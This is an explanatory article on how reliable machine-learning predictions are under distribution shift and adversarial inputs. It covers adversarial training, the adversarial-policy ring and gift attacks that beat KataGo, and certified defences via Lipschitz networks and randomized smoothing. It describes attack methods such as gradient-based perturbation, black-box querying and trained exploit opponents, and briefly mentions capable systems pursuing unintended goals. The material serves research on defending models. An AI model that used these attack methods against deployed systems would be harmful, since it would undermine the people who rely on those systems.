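# Reliable machine learning predictions on unfamiliar and adversarial inputs

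## What it means to rely on a prediction when anyone can choose the input

A machine learning model, such as a spam filter, face recognition system or chatbot, is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Developers normally test a model on data much like the data it learned from, but once it is in use, anyone may give it any input. Some inputs are unfamiliar by accident, as when a hospital buys a new scanner and the images look different. Others come from people who want the model to fail. Robustness researchers study how far anyone can rely on the output in either case.

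A classifier is a model that sorts each input into one of a fixed list of classes, such as spam and legitimate mail. A neural network classifier computes a number $z_k$ for each class $k$ and usually turns these numbers into scores with the formula $e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. The scores lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. People tend to read a score of 0.98 as a 98 percent chance of being right, but the formula doesn't guarantee this. Because the scores must add up to 1, a classifier for cats and dogs has to split the total between those two classes even when the input is a photo of a toaster, and it may well give one of them 0.98.

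To measure test accuracy, a developer sets some labelled examples aside, trains on the rest, and counts how many of the held-back examples the model gets right. If it gets 95 percent of 10,000 right, sampling theory puts the true figure within about 0.4 percentage points of that, with 95 percent confidence. The true figure here is

$$P_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\,[f(x)=y],$$

the probability that the model $f$ gives the correct label $y$ for an input $x$ from the source $\mathcal{D}$. That source is the training distribution: whatever process produced the training examples, treated as a probability distribution. The 0.4 points hold only for future inputs from $\mathcal{D}$.

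If inputs start to come from another source, $Q$, accuracy changes by at most the total variation distance between $\mathcal{D}$ and $Q$, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. If the distance is small, accuracy can change only slightly. But an attacker who sends only inputs that $\mathcal{D}$ almost never produces makes the distance close to 1, and the bound then allows almost any change in accuracy.

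### How inputs escape control

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one from any source other than the training distribution. Such inputs cause different trouble depending on what has changed.

Under covariate shift, the inputs change between training and use, but the correct label for each input stays the same. The new scanner, for example, produces grainier images, but the correct label for a tumour is still "tumour", which is on the classifier's list. Under semantic shift, some inputs belong to none of the listed classes, like the toaster. Any label the classifier gives them is wrong, so the only good response is abstention, which means making no prediction.

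An adversarial input is one chosen to make a model err. Most research has studied small changes, where the attacker starts from an ordinary photograph and alters each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$, too little for a person to notice, until the predicted class changes. Small changes are convenient to study because the set of allowed inputs can be described exactly and the correct label almost certainly stays the same. Outside the laboratory, attackers don't have to keep their changes small, and an unrestricted attacker can submit any input.

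The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a vocabulary for such attacks. Its latest version, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and colleagues, 2026), is a draft open for comment until 18 December. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the model's life at which they occur. NIST (2026) says the draft focuses on attacks on agentic systems, which take actions as well as give answers. NIST now writes "SI", for super intelligence, where earlier editions had "AI". The draft builds on the March 2025 edition, in which Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) define an adversarial example as a modified test input that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave. The definition of adversarial input above is slightly wider because it also covers unmodified inputs that an attacker selects.

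Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers' goals into denying others the use of a system, extracting private information from it, and making it produce wrong outputs. An attack of the last kind on a finished model is an evasion attack. (Corrupting the training data is poisoning, a separate problem.) They also grade what the attacker knows:

- In a white-box attack the attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data and the network's design.
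- In a black-box attack the attacker knows little or nothing and can at most send inputs and look at the answers.
- Gray-box attacks lie between, for instance when the attacker knows the design of the network but not its parameters.

A threat model combines these choices by stating which inputs an attacker may choose and what the attacker knows, for example "sees every parameter, and may change each pixel by at most 8 of 256 brightness levels". An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it is meant to defeat. Keeping a model's parameters secret is weak protection, so assuming a white-box attacker, who can see them, is less unrealistic than it may look. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent black-box methods, which work without seeing the parameters, typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to fool an image classifier. An attacker can also train a substitute model,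 develop an attack against it, and use that attack on the real target.

Real attackers often use much cruder methods. In the second half of 2020 the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool the face checks it ran for US state workforce agencies. People wore masks, or used deepfakes or pictures of someone else. US federal prosecutors say that a New Jersey man wearing various wigs later got fake driving licences past the same service as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud. Vassilev and colleagues also recount a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial ones. The attackers had merely cropped, masked or blurred images. The system had already set those samples aside for human analysts, so they don't measure what got through with a confident score. They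 do make it doubtful that a defence against invisible pixel changes would have covered what attackers were sending.

Vassilev and colleagues point out that adversarial inputs may also come from the training distribution, so they don't have to look unfamiliar. A model with 95 percent accuracy gets one ordinary input in twenty wrong, and an attacker with time to search needs to find only one of those mistakes.

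### Two rules that fit the same data

No learning algorithm, however good, can get every input right, as a small example shows. A mail filter checks only whether the recipient knows the sender and whether the message contains a link. In the training data, every spam message came from an unknown sender and had a link, while every legitimate message came from a known sender and had none.

| Message | Sender | Link | If the sender decides | If the link decides |
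|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam in training | unknown | yes | spam | spam |
| Legitimate mail in training | known | no | legitimate | legitimate |
| New message | known | yes | legitimate | spam |

Both labelling rules fit the training data perfectly but disagree about the new message, so any prediction the filter makes for it is wrong under one of them. Choosing the prediction at random does not help, because if the filter predicts "spam" with probability $p$, it errs with probability $p$ under the sender rule and $1-p$ under the link rule, and the larger of these is at least one half. More training data from the same source does not help either, because it only adds messages like the first two. An attacker who finds such a message can send it repeatedly and raise the error rate on incoming mail as high as they like.

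The fact that criminals hijack known accounts is a reason to think the link matters, but that knowledge comes from outside the training data. Using it means making an assumption about which rules are plausible, and a strong enough assumption is one way around the impossibility. Assuming covariate shift alone doesn't help here, because each rule stays the same between training and use, and the two still disagree. It would help to also assume that new inputs fall only where training inputs fell, or that the true rule belongs to a family so narrow that only one member fits the training data.

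Another option is to restrict the set of inputs and make no claims about mail from known senders that contains links. The filter could also abstain on such mail and pass it to a person. Abstaining always makes the filter less useful, and a filter that abstains on everything is useless even though it makes no mistakes. Abstaining on exactly the attacks is also harder than it sounds. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result by Florian Tramèr that detecting adversarial examples is equivalent to classifying them robustly, which is the original problem.

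The impossibility in the mail example comes from missing information, but other impossibility results have different causes. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, extends Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof, to argue that no set of guardrails around an AI system is robust against all adversarial prompts. This limit on checking would remain even if everyone agreed on the correct answer to every prompt.

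### Four questions for any guarantee

No guarantee can cover everything, so it helps to find out what a particular one covers. Two guarantees both called "robust" can differ on all of the following points.

1. Which inputs does it cover? The answer may be inputs from the training distribution, every image within a given distance of a test image, every input in a stated range, or anything at all.
2. Does it promise a correct answer or only an unchanged one? A classifier that answers "cat" to everything is perfectly stable. A certificate, which is a computed proof covering every input in a stated set, often shows only that the prediction stays the same across the set, and if the prediction was wrong to begin with it stays wrong.
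3. Does it hold for each input or on average? An average of 95 percent is fine for somebody whose inputs arrive at random. It is worth much less against an attacker who can aim at the other 5 percent.
4. What does it cost in accuracy, abstentions or computing? Vassilev and colleagues describe an inherent trade-off between robustness and accuracy. They add that formal verification, which proves properties of a system mathematically, is so expensive that fields such as avionics use it mainly where regulations require it.

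### Adversarial training, and what passing a test is worth

Adversarial training is a good first case for these questions. It means training on inputs that someone has altered to maximise the model's error, so that the model learns to resist them. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a problem with a maximum inside a minimum:

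$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

$\theta$ stands for the network's parameters and $L$ for the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. $S$ is the set of changes the attacker may make, which is the input half of the threat model. In the inner maximum, the attacker finds the allowed change $\delta$ that raises the loss most for a given image $x$. In the outer minimum, the defender chooses parameters that keep the loss after these worst changes low, on average over the training distribution.

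Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent. The attack begins at a random point within the allowed set. In each round, it finds which direction raises the loss for each pixel, moves every pixel a small step in that direction, and returns the image to the allowed set if it has left. After several rounds, they train the network on the altered image with its original label.

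If the true inner maximum were small for an image, no allowed change to that image could fool the network. This would guarantee the correct label under small changes to images from the training distribution, as long as no allowed change alters what the picture shows. Because the formula averages over images, the network could still fail on some of them. Training this way requires extra computing at every step and a larger network, and it usually reduces accuracy on unaltered images.

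In practice, the defender knows only the highest loss that the attack found, and the true maximum may be higher. To investigate, Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attacker who relies on gradients alone would find a much higher loss, but granted that isolated worse points could exist. The experiment is decent evidence about that kind of attacker, but it searched only a tiny part of the space. For a handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels, the set of allowed changes is a cube with $2^{784}$ corners, roughly 1 followed by 236 zeros. Their best networks of 2017 correctly classified 89 percent of handwritten digits and 46 percent of small colour photographs under their strongest attacks. These figures are upper limits on worst-case accuracy, because a better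 attack could lower them.

The track record of other defences is a reason to take that gap seriously. Vassilev and colleagues describe a history of defences that did well against weak attacks and failed against stronger ones. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed 10 methods for detecting adversarial examples, and Tramèr and co-authors circumvented 13 defences with adaptive attacks. Adversarial training has held up better than most defences, and Vassilev and colleagues count it among the most promising approaches. But a network that resists every known attack may still fail against a new one, and training against small pixel changes gives no assurance that the network will correctly classify someone wearing a wig.

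In February 2018, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano named three routes to good behaviour in the worst case: adversarial training, verification and transparency, which means looking inside a model to learn when it would fail. He thought adversarial training was limited by how long it takes to find failures. If finding the $N$th failure takes $2^N$ seconds, the model will fail in use in ways that its developers never found. Verification replaces the search with a proof, but proofs about complex models are very hard and first require an exact definition of bad behaviour. Transparency might help with both by directing the search towards likely failures.

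Christiano's main worry was a system that stays competent while pursuing a goal nobody intended. He distinguished this from "benign" failures, in which a model handles an unfamiliar input badly, perhaps to an attacker's advantage. He thought it was neither necessary nor possible to eliminate benign failures in the worst case. The fooled mail filter and face check are benign in his sense, even if they lose a lot of money. His three routes did not include abstention, which can limit such failures without requiring the model to get every answer right.

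## A superhuman Go program beaten by weak opponents

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Touching stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by filling every empty point next to it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Programs overtook the best humans in 2016 and 2017. KataGo, which David Wu published in 2019, was the strongest publicly available program when researchers attacked it in 2022.

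KataGo combines a neural network with a search. For any position, the network gives each possible move a probability and estimates the chance of winning. The search tries continuations and runs the network on each new position. Its size is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before choosing a move. Without search, the 2022 network played about as well as a top-100 European player. With 4,096 visits per move, it was much stronger than any human.

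### Why Go should have been easy

The mail filter failed because its training data lacked information it needed. Go doesn't have this problem, because the rules determine which side wins any position under best play, even if nobody can compute the answer. An unfamiliar position is therefore only covariate shift.

The attacker also has little freedom, since it can only place a stone or pass. KataGo learned by playing against itself, so every training game had an opponent trying to win. Mathematicians have proved that idealised versions of self-play end in a strategy no opponent can exploit.

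Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) add in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that Go, unlike image classification, has no basic trade-off between robustness and ordinary skill. KataGo's average play is also far beyond human level. If high average skill ever brought worst-case reliability, Go would be a likely place to see it.

### Training an opponent against a frozen copy

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) froze a copy of KataGo so that it could not learn from its losses, and trained a second program to beat it. Under their gray-box threat model, the attacking program could feed KataGo's network any position and read the output, but had no access to the parameters. It made only legal moves in the games.

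The attacker started from random parameters and trained only on its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo and not to imitate it. Its search differed from KataGo's in one important respect. A self-play program predicts its opponent's replies with its own network, whereas the attacker predicted them with KataGo's. At its own turns, it explored the move $c$ with the highest value of

$$\bar V(c)+\alpha\,\pi(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{N-1}}{1+N(c)}.$$

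$\bar V(c)$ is the average estimated value of the positions examined after move $c$, $\pi(c)$ is the probability the attacker's network gives the move, $N$ is the number of positions examined so far, $N(c)$ is the number of those that follow $c$, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The first term favours moves that have looked good, and the second favours plausible moves that the search has hardly tried. An attacker that loses every game learns little, so the researchers trained it first against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as its win rate rose.

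The first attacker the researchers trained won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without search. Training it took 0.13 percent of the computing used to train KataGo. The attacker lured KataGo into passing too early. A Go game ends when both players pass in succession, so the attacker then passed too and won on points. After the researchers gave KataGo a hand-written rule against passing too early, this attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

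They repeated the procedure against the patched program, and the new attacker found a different way to win. It won all 1,048 games against patched KataGo playing without search, and 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against the unpatched version with 4,096 visits. Training the attacker took 2,223 GPU-days (days of work by one V100, a data-centre chip), which Wang and colleagues estimated at 14 percent of the compute used to train KataGo. Tseng and colleagues later revised the share to 10 percent.

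A much better Go player would also beat KataGo, which would say nothing about robustness. But this attacker is a bad player and loses to human amateurs. The amateurs beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals. A rating reflects average results against the usual opponents, while robustness depends on

$$\min_{a\in A}\; P(\text{KataGo beats } a),$$

where $A$ is the set of opponents an attacker could afford to train. This is the same kind of worst case as in adversarial training, with opponents in place of pixel changes. One attacker that wins 97.3 percent of the time shows that the minimum is at most 2.7 percent, and no number of victories over professionals can raise it.

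### A ring of stones

The attacker gets KataGo to build a large group in a ring around some of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. A human in KataGo's position would easily prevent this by capturing the stones inside the ring first. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99 percent for most of the game and often collapses only one move before it loses the ring, too late to serve as a warning.

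Wu offered an explanation in a comment on *Go has been un-solved*, an online discussion of the attack. To judge whether a group will survive, a player has to count the empty points next to it. The network probably learned a shortcut in which neighbouring stones pass counts to one another. Wu estimated that such a shortcut works in more than 99.9 percent of cases, and large rings are rare in self-play, so training did little to teach the network the correct method. He was more than 70 percent confident that this explanation was broadly right.

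Other programs have the same weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. A player that loses to amateurs should not win any games against them. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert among the researchers, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90 percent of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without a computer's help. He even won after giving the bot nine free stones, though a human professional with that lead would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since used ring attacks against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai.

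### Three attempts at a defence

In December 2022 Wu began starting 0.08 percent of KataGo's self-play games from hand-built ring positions, later raising the share to a few tenths of a percent. Early in this training, Wu reported in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, where he posted as lightvector, that the network had improved mostly in positions close to the final capture. He thought it was "probably still quite exploitable" by anyone who set the trap further ahead. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 50 games against the new network, even when the network used only 32 visits. But Wang and colleagues trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it won 47 percent of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different ring.

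Tseng and colleagues then tested later networks and found an unrelated weakness. Their "gift" attacker sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones as if it could recapture. The rules forbid the recapture because it would repeat an earlier board position. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network receives an input that marks such illegal moves. In February 2024, Wu added positions from this attack and a newer ring attack to KataGo's training. The researchers trained another ring attacker that beat the May 2024 network.

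Hand-built positions cover only attacks that somebody has already found. Tseng and colleagues therefore also tried automated training, alternating between KataGo and the attacker for nine rounds. In each round, they trained KataGo with 18 percent of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself until its results stopped improving, then retrained the attacker against the improved KataGo. At 256 visits, each version of KataGo soon won more than 95 percent of games against the attacker it had trained on, and it kept its resistance to earlier ones. But a variant of the ring attack could still beat each version. To a human, the variants differ only subtly and are equally easy to stop.

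Their remaining defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. A convolutional network builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, so a ring that spans half the board is hard for it to handle. A vision transformer lets distant points influence each other directly. The researchers trained one from scratch by self-play, and it reached the level of top humans at 32,768 visits per move, winning two of three games against professionals. The original ring attacker, which had never played against this network, won 2.5 percent of games at 512 visits. After retraining, it won most of them.

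| Defended program | Freshly trained attack | Games won by the attacker | Attacker's training computing, relative to the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built positions, December 2023 | gift | 91% at 512 visits | 6% |
| Hand-built positions, December 2023 | ring | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 | 13% |
| Hand-built positions, May 2024 | ring | 75% at 4,096 visits, 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
| Nine rounds | ring, attacker from the last round | 59% at 4,096 visits, 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
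| Nine rounds | ring, attacker trained separately | 81% at 512 visits, 4% at 4,096 | 5% |
| Vision transformer | ring | 78% at 65,536 visits | 467% |

The 467 percent mostly reflects how briefly the researchers trained the transformer, rather than a successful defense. It also includes the compute used to train the original attacker. Retraining that attacker took about 410 GPU-days, compared with 563 for training the transformer.

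The nine rounds took about 6,600 GPU-days, mostly to train attackers, while the separately trained attacker needed only 1,401. The final program also became weaker at ordinary Go, losing 66 percent of its games to the 2022 network it had started from, though robustness may not require this trade-off in principle.

The transformer result is evidence against blaming convolutions alone, but it doesn't address the other half of Wu's explanation, that rings are scarce in self-play. Tseng and colleagues also suspect self-play, because training only against an opponent with the same blind spots gives a program no incentive to explore them. They don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

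### Search, cost and ordinary use

More search helps KataGo, but unevenly. The win rate of the attacker trained separately against the nine-round program fell from 81 percent to 4 percent when the program went from 512 to 4,096 visits. Against the 2022 network, the original ring attacker still won 72 percent of 50 games at ten million visits, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer. Search relies on the same network to decide where to look, so it may not examine the losing line until the capture is close.

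The defences increased the compute needed to find an attack, and most people would not use a thousand GPU-days to win at Go. But this protects a program less when an attack can be reused once it has been found, as was the case here. A human expert copied several of the attacks on the defended programs by hand, and a poster in the *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* thread pointed to a mid-level amateur who reported using the ring trick online.

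Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing. Defending against a large enough collection of attacks might therefore remove the weakness, if finding the attacks took less computing. In their nine rounds, the attacks took 18 times as much computing as the defence. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches directly for varied situations in which a program fails, without training an opponent. Other options are to train against a population of different opponents, or to keep updating the program while it is in use so that an attacker has no fixed target.

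All the attacks above were on networks from 2022 to 2024, and KataGo has changed since. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks* page, training to fix blind spots and misjudged positions continued through 2025. That year, in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues tested a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. By their measure, on 24 games by the original ring attacker, the attack's chance of success was 70 percent with a purely convolutional network and 24 percent with the mixed one. The mixed network was also stronger in normal play. This is good evidence that the design matters. But an adaptive attacker would train against the new network instead of replaying old games, and the three defences of 2024 had also done well against old attacks.

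The KataGo project released transformer networks in 2026. The Go analysis service AI Sensei adopted them, and its *Transformers are here* reports much stronger analysis with fewer misreadings of complicated fights. Those gains are in ordinary games, and finding out whether the networks' worst-case play has also improved would require training a new attacker against them.

KataGo did lose a widely reported match that July, but for a different reason. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 with a two-stone head start. Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) puts the head start at about 17 points and adds that KataGo had only 20 seconds per move. Shin protected his lead by avoiding fights and won the deciding game by 11.5 points, according to Guancha's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). Few people had expected him to win. Shin needed two extra stones to beat KataGo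 at ordinary Go, whereas Pelrine could give a KataGo bot nine and still win with the ring trick.

For many purposes, a patched KataGo is good enough. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) uses it to measure the tension in a position. Using games KataGo had played against itself, the researchers checked that their measure held steady when they changed the amount of search and other settings. That check is reasonable when nobody is trying to corrupt the measurement, but individual evaluations can still be wrong. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) reports that most main lines on the 9 by 9 board stayed stable, while the evaluations of some side variations swung widely. A student reviewing a game can tolerate occasional errors like these, but someone who bets money on KataGo against a stranger cannot assume that errors will stay occasional, because the stranger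 chooses the positions.

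## An image classifier with a proof against small changes

KataGo's developers could patch the attacks they knew about, but they couldn't show that none were left. For an image classifier, such a proof is possible if the attacker can make only small changes to the image. A certified classifier gives an answer and a radius, and every image within that distance of the input gets the same answer. This guarantee holds even against adaptive attacks by someone who knows all the parameters.

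A computer stores a colour image as a list of brightness values, three per pixel, which researchers rescale to lie between 0 and 1. If an attacker adds a change $\delta$ to this list, researchers usually measure its size by the Euclidean distance $\|\delta\|$, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the individual values.

### From a gap between scores to a safe distance

Let $F(x)$ be the list of raw class scores, the numbers $z_k$ that a network computes before turning them into scores that add up to 1. A Lipschitz constant $L$ is an upper limit on how much a function's output can change per unit of change in its input:

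$$\|F(x+\delta)-F(x)\|\le L\,\|\delta\| \quad\text{for all } x \text{ and } \delta.$$

Suppose class $y$ has the highest raw score and $j$ is any other class. For the answer to switch to $j$, the gap $F_y-F_j$ has to shrink to zero. If the attack changes $F_y$ by $a$ and $F_j$ by $b$, the gap changes by $a-b$, which is never larger than $\sqrt2\,\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$. The second root is at most the size of the change in the whole list of scores, and so at most $L\|\delta\|$. The gap therefore changes by at most $\sqrt2\,L\|\delta\|$, and the answer stays the same as long as

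$$\|\delta\| < \frac{F_y(x)-\max_{j\ne y}F_j(x)}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

With a gap of 0.5 and a constant of 1, the radius is $0.5/1.414$, or about 0.35. In the worst case, an attack lowers the top score by 0.25 and raises the runner-up by 0.25.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that this certificate requires only a single run of the network, which is needed anyway to compute the scores. The certificate is also available for every input, whether or not the input resembles the training data.

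In use, the classifier receives the altered image, not the original. The certificate still helps because distance is the same in both directions. If the altered image has a radius of 0.35 and the attacker moved it by less than that, the original would have received the same answer. But moving an image by $\varepsilon$ can reduce its radius by $\varepsilon$, so only images that started with a radius of more than $2\varepsilon$ are sure to keep a certificate for $\varepsilon$. A system that abstains when it cannot certify an image for $\varepsilon$ would never return an answer changed by an attacker limited to $\varepsilon$, but the attacker could make it abstain more often. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) builds this abstention into the classifier as an extra class meaning "cannot certify".

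### Layers that never stretch

Most ordinary networks also have a finite Lipschitz constant, but nobody knows its exact value. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives an upper limit that is usually far too high, so the radii it yields are tiny. The true constant can also be large, so a large gap is not a sign of safety unless the constant is known. Brau and colleagues started from one small photograph and followed the gap of an ordinary network, ResNet-56, in the direction in which it shrinks. The gap fell from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07. On the same photograph, a network built to have a constant of 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24.

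A network is a chain of layers, so developers can control its Lipschitz constant layer by layer. Each layer mostly multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, and the Lipschitz constant of that step is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector. Small deviations from 1 compound quickly. Over 32 layers, a factor of 1.1 per layer multiplies to 21, which makes the certificates nearly useless. A factor of 0.9 multiplies to 0.03, so the differences between images almost vanish before they reach the scores. An orthogonal matrix avoids both problems because it only rotates or reflects vectors, which preserves every distance. A chain of orthogonal matrices also preserves every distance, however long it is.

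The difficulty is keeping the matrices orthogonal during training, since an ordinary training step destroys the property. Some developers add a penalty for deviating, which brings the matrices close to orthogonal but not all the way. Others train unrestricted numbers and convert them into an orthogonal matrix by a formula, which costs extra computing at every step. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, changed the training step itself. They remove the part of the step that would break orthogonality and turn what remains into a small rotation, by which they multiply the old matrix. The exact rotation is the matrix exponential

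$$e^{A}=I+A+\tfrac12A^2+\tfrac16A^3+\dots,$$

which is expensive to compute. Large networks learn in small steps, so $A$ is small and the first three to five terms are nearly always enough. The remaining errors accumulate, and once per pass through the training data Hu and colleagues replace each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

An image network must also combine information from neighbouring pixels. It normally does this with convolutions, which compute each output value as a weighted sum over a small neighbourhood. Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution on a single channel (one of the grids of numbers that represent the image inside the network) preserves all distances only if exactly one of its weights is non-zero and that weight is 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the channel and possibly changes its sign. LipNeXt therefore uses shifts instead of convolutions. In the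 standard version, each block shifts a quarter of the channels by one position up, down, left or right, and orthogonal matrices mix the channels before and after. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, removing the shifts lowered accuracy from 85.0 to 62.2 percent.

Each block then replaces the values in three quarters of the channels with their absolute values. This keeps the network from being a single rotation, and it cannot increase the distance between two inputs.

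A network with a constant of 1 can still have certified radii close to zero if it gives every class almost the same score. The training loss therefore has to penalise score gaps that are too small for a chosen radius. Hu and colleagues trained for radii up to 1.5 times the one they planned to test.

### How small the radii are

Researchers usually report certified robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which there is a proof that no change within a given radius would alter the classification. Hu and colleagues tested LipNeXt on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, and trained a separate network for each of two radii. The network for radius 36/255, with 2 billion parameters, classified 57.0 percent of the images correctly, and 41.2 percent were both correct and certified. For radius 1, the figures were 41.0 and 22.4 percent.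 Training for the larger radius thus lowered ordinary accuracy by 16 percentage points.

These radii are very small. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and the square root of that is about 388. If an attacker spreads a change of 36/255 evenly across the image, each value moves by 36/388 of a level, or less than a tenth of a level, on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. Image files store only whole levels, so the attacker could change at most 1,296 values by one level each, which is less than 1% of them. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) equates the larger radius of 1 to changing one pixel by 255 levels, 100 pixels by 25 levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels.

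At the smaller radius, LipNeXt is only slightly better than its predecessors. BRONet, a Lipschitz network with 86 million parameters, reached 37.6 percent there, and 40.7 percent with computer-generated images added to its training data. LipNeXt used no such images on ImageNet. The improvement is clearer at radius 1, where LipNeXt reached 22.4 percent, compared with 14.2 percent for the earlier LiResNet. Increasing LipNeXt's size from 1 to 2 billion parameters added only 0.9 points at the smaller radius and 1.3 at the larger one.

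### Voting under random noise

Randomized smoothing reaches a certificate without restricting the network at all. It turns any classifier, called the base classifier, into a new one:

1. Choose a noise level $\sigma$ and make many copies of the input image.
2. To every brightness value in every copy, add a separate random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$.
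3. Run the base classifier on each copy. The class with the most votes is the new classifier's answer.
4. Use the votes to find a lower limit $p$ on the probability that the base classifier chooses this class for a noisy copy. If $p$ is above one half, the answer cannot change within the radius

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

$\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. For $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.9$, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28 and the radius is 0.64. Cohen and colleagues also give a version that uses an upper limit $p_B$ on the runner-up's probability, $R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$. If that limit is 5 percent, the radius in the example grows to 0.73.

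The formula works because moving the image by $\delta$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$, and the old and new clouds overlap heavily when $\delta$ is small compared with $\sigma$. Cohen and colleagues asked which base classifier, among all that choose the winning class with probability $p$, would lose the most votes from such a move. It is one that splits the space of images along a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$. Its vote share falls to

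$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right).$$

In the example, this reaches one half when $\|\delta\|$ is 0.64, so no base classifier can lose its majority at a smaller $\|\delta\|$. They also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed from the probabilities alone.

Smoothing and LipNeXt both rely on a bound on the Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues show that $\Phi^{-1}$ of the smoothed probability has a Lipschitz constant of $1/\sigma$ for any base classifier. With $\sigma=0.5$, a typical noisy copy of a 224 by 224 image lies at a distance of about 194 from the original, which is 300 times the certified radius. The base classifier has to recognise objects through this noise, so accuracy falls as $\sigma$ rises.

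Nobody can compute the probability exactly for a neural network, so it has to be estimated by sampling. If 900 of 1,000 copies vote for the winner, the true probability might be below 0.9. With a 0.1 percent chance of error allowed, the lower limit is about 0.87, which reduces the radius from 0.64 to 0.56. With 100,000 copies and the same share of votes, the radius is 0.63. Even a unanimous vote of 100,000 copies gives a radius of only 1.9, because no finite sample can show that the probability is exactly 1.

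Hu and colleagues argue that error rates of up to 0.1 percent make smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses. This objection seems weak, because in the example with 100,000 copies, reducing the chance of error to one in a billion shrinks the radius only from 0.63 to 0.62.

Their complaint about computing time is more serious. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time needed to certify 50,000 ImageNet images, with up to 100,000 copies each, at over 1,500 GPU-hours, or nearly two minutes per image. In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) built Lipschitz networks that assign a class to every pixel of a street scene, and certified images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels in under 0.1 seconds. This was about 600 times faster than smoothing with comparable certificates. A car could use these networks while driving, but smoothing would be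 too slow.

Several groups are trying to make smoothing faster. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a nearly tenfold speedup from calculating the effect of the noise on a simplified, locally linear version of the network. *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the vote, then corrects its predictions using calibration images. This kind of correction normally assumes that later images come from the same source as the calibration images, and an attacker can break that assumption.

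### Comparing the results

| Method on ImageNet | Radius | Correct | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet, with generated images | 36/255 (0.14) | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | 36/255 (0.14) | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| Randomized smoothing, 2019 | 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| LiResNet | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| Randomized smoothing, 2019 | 1 | 57% | 37% |

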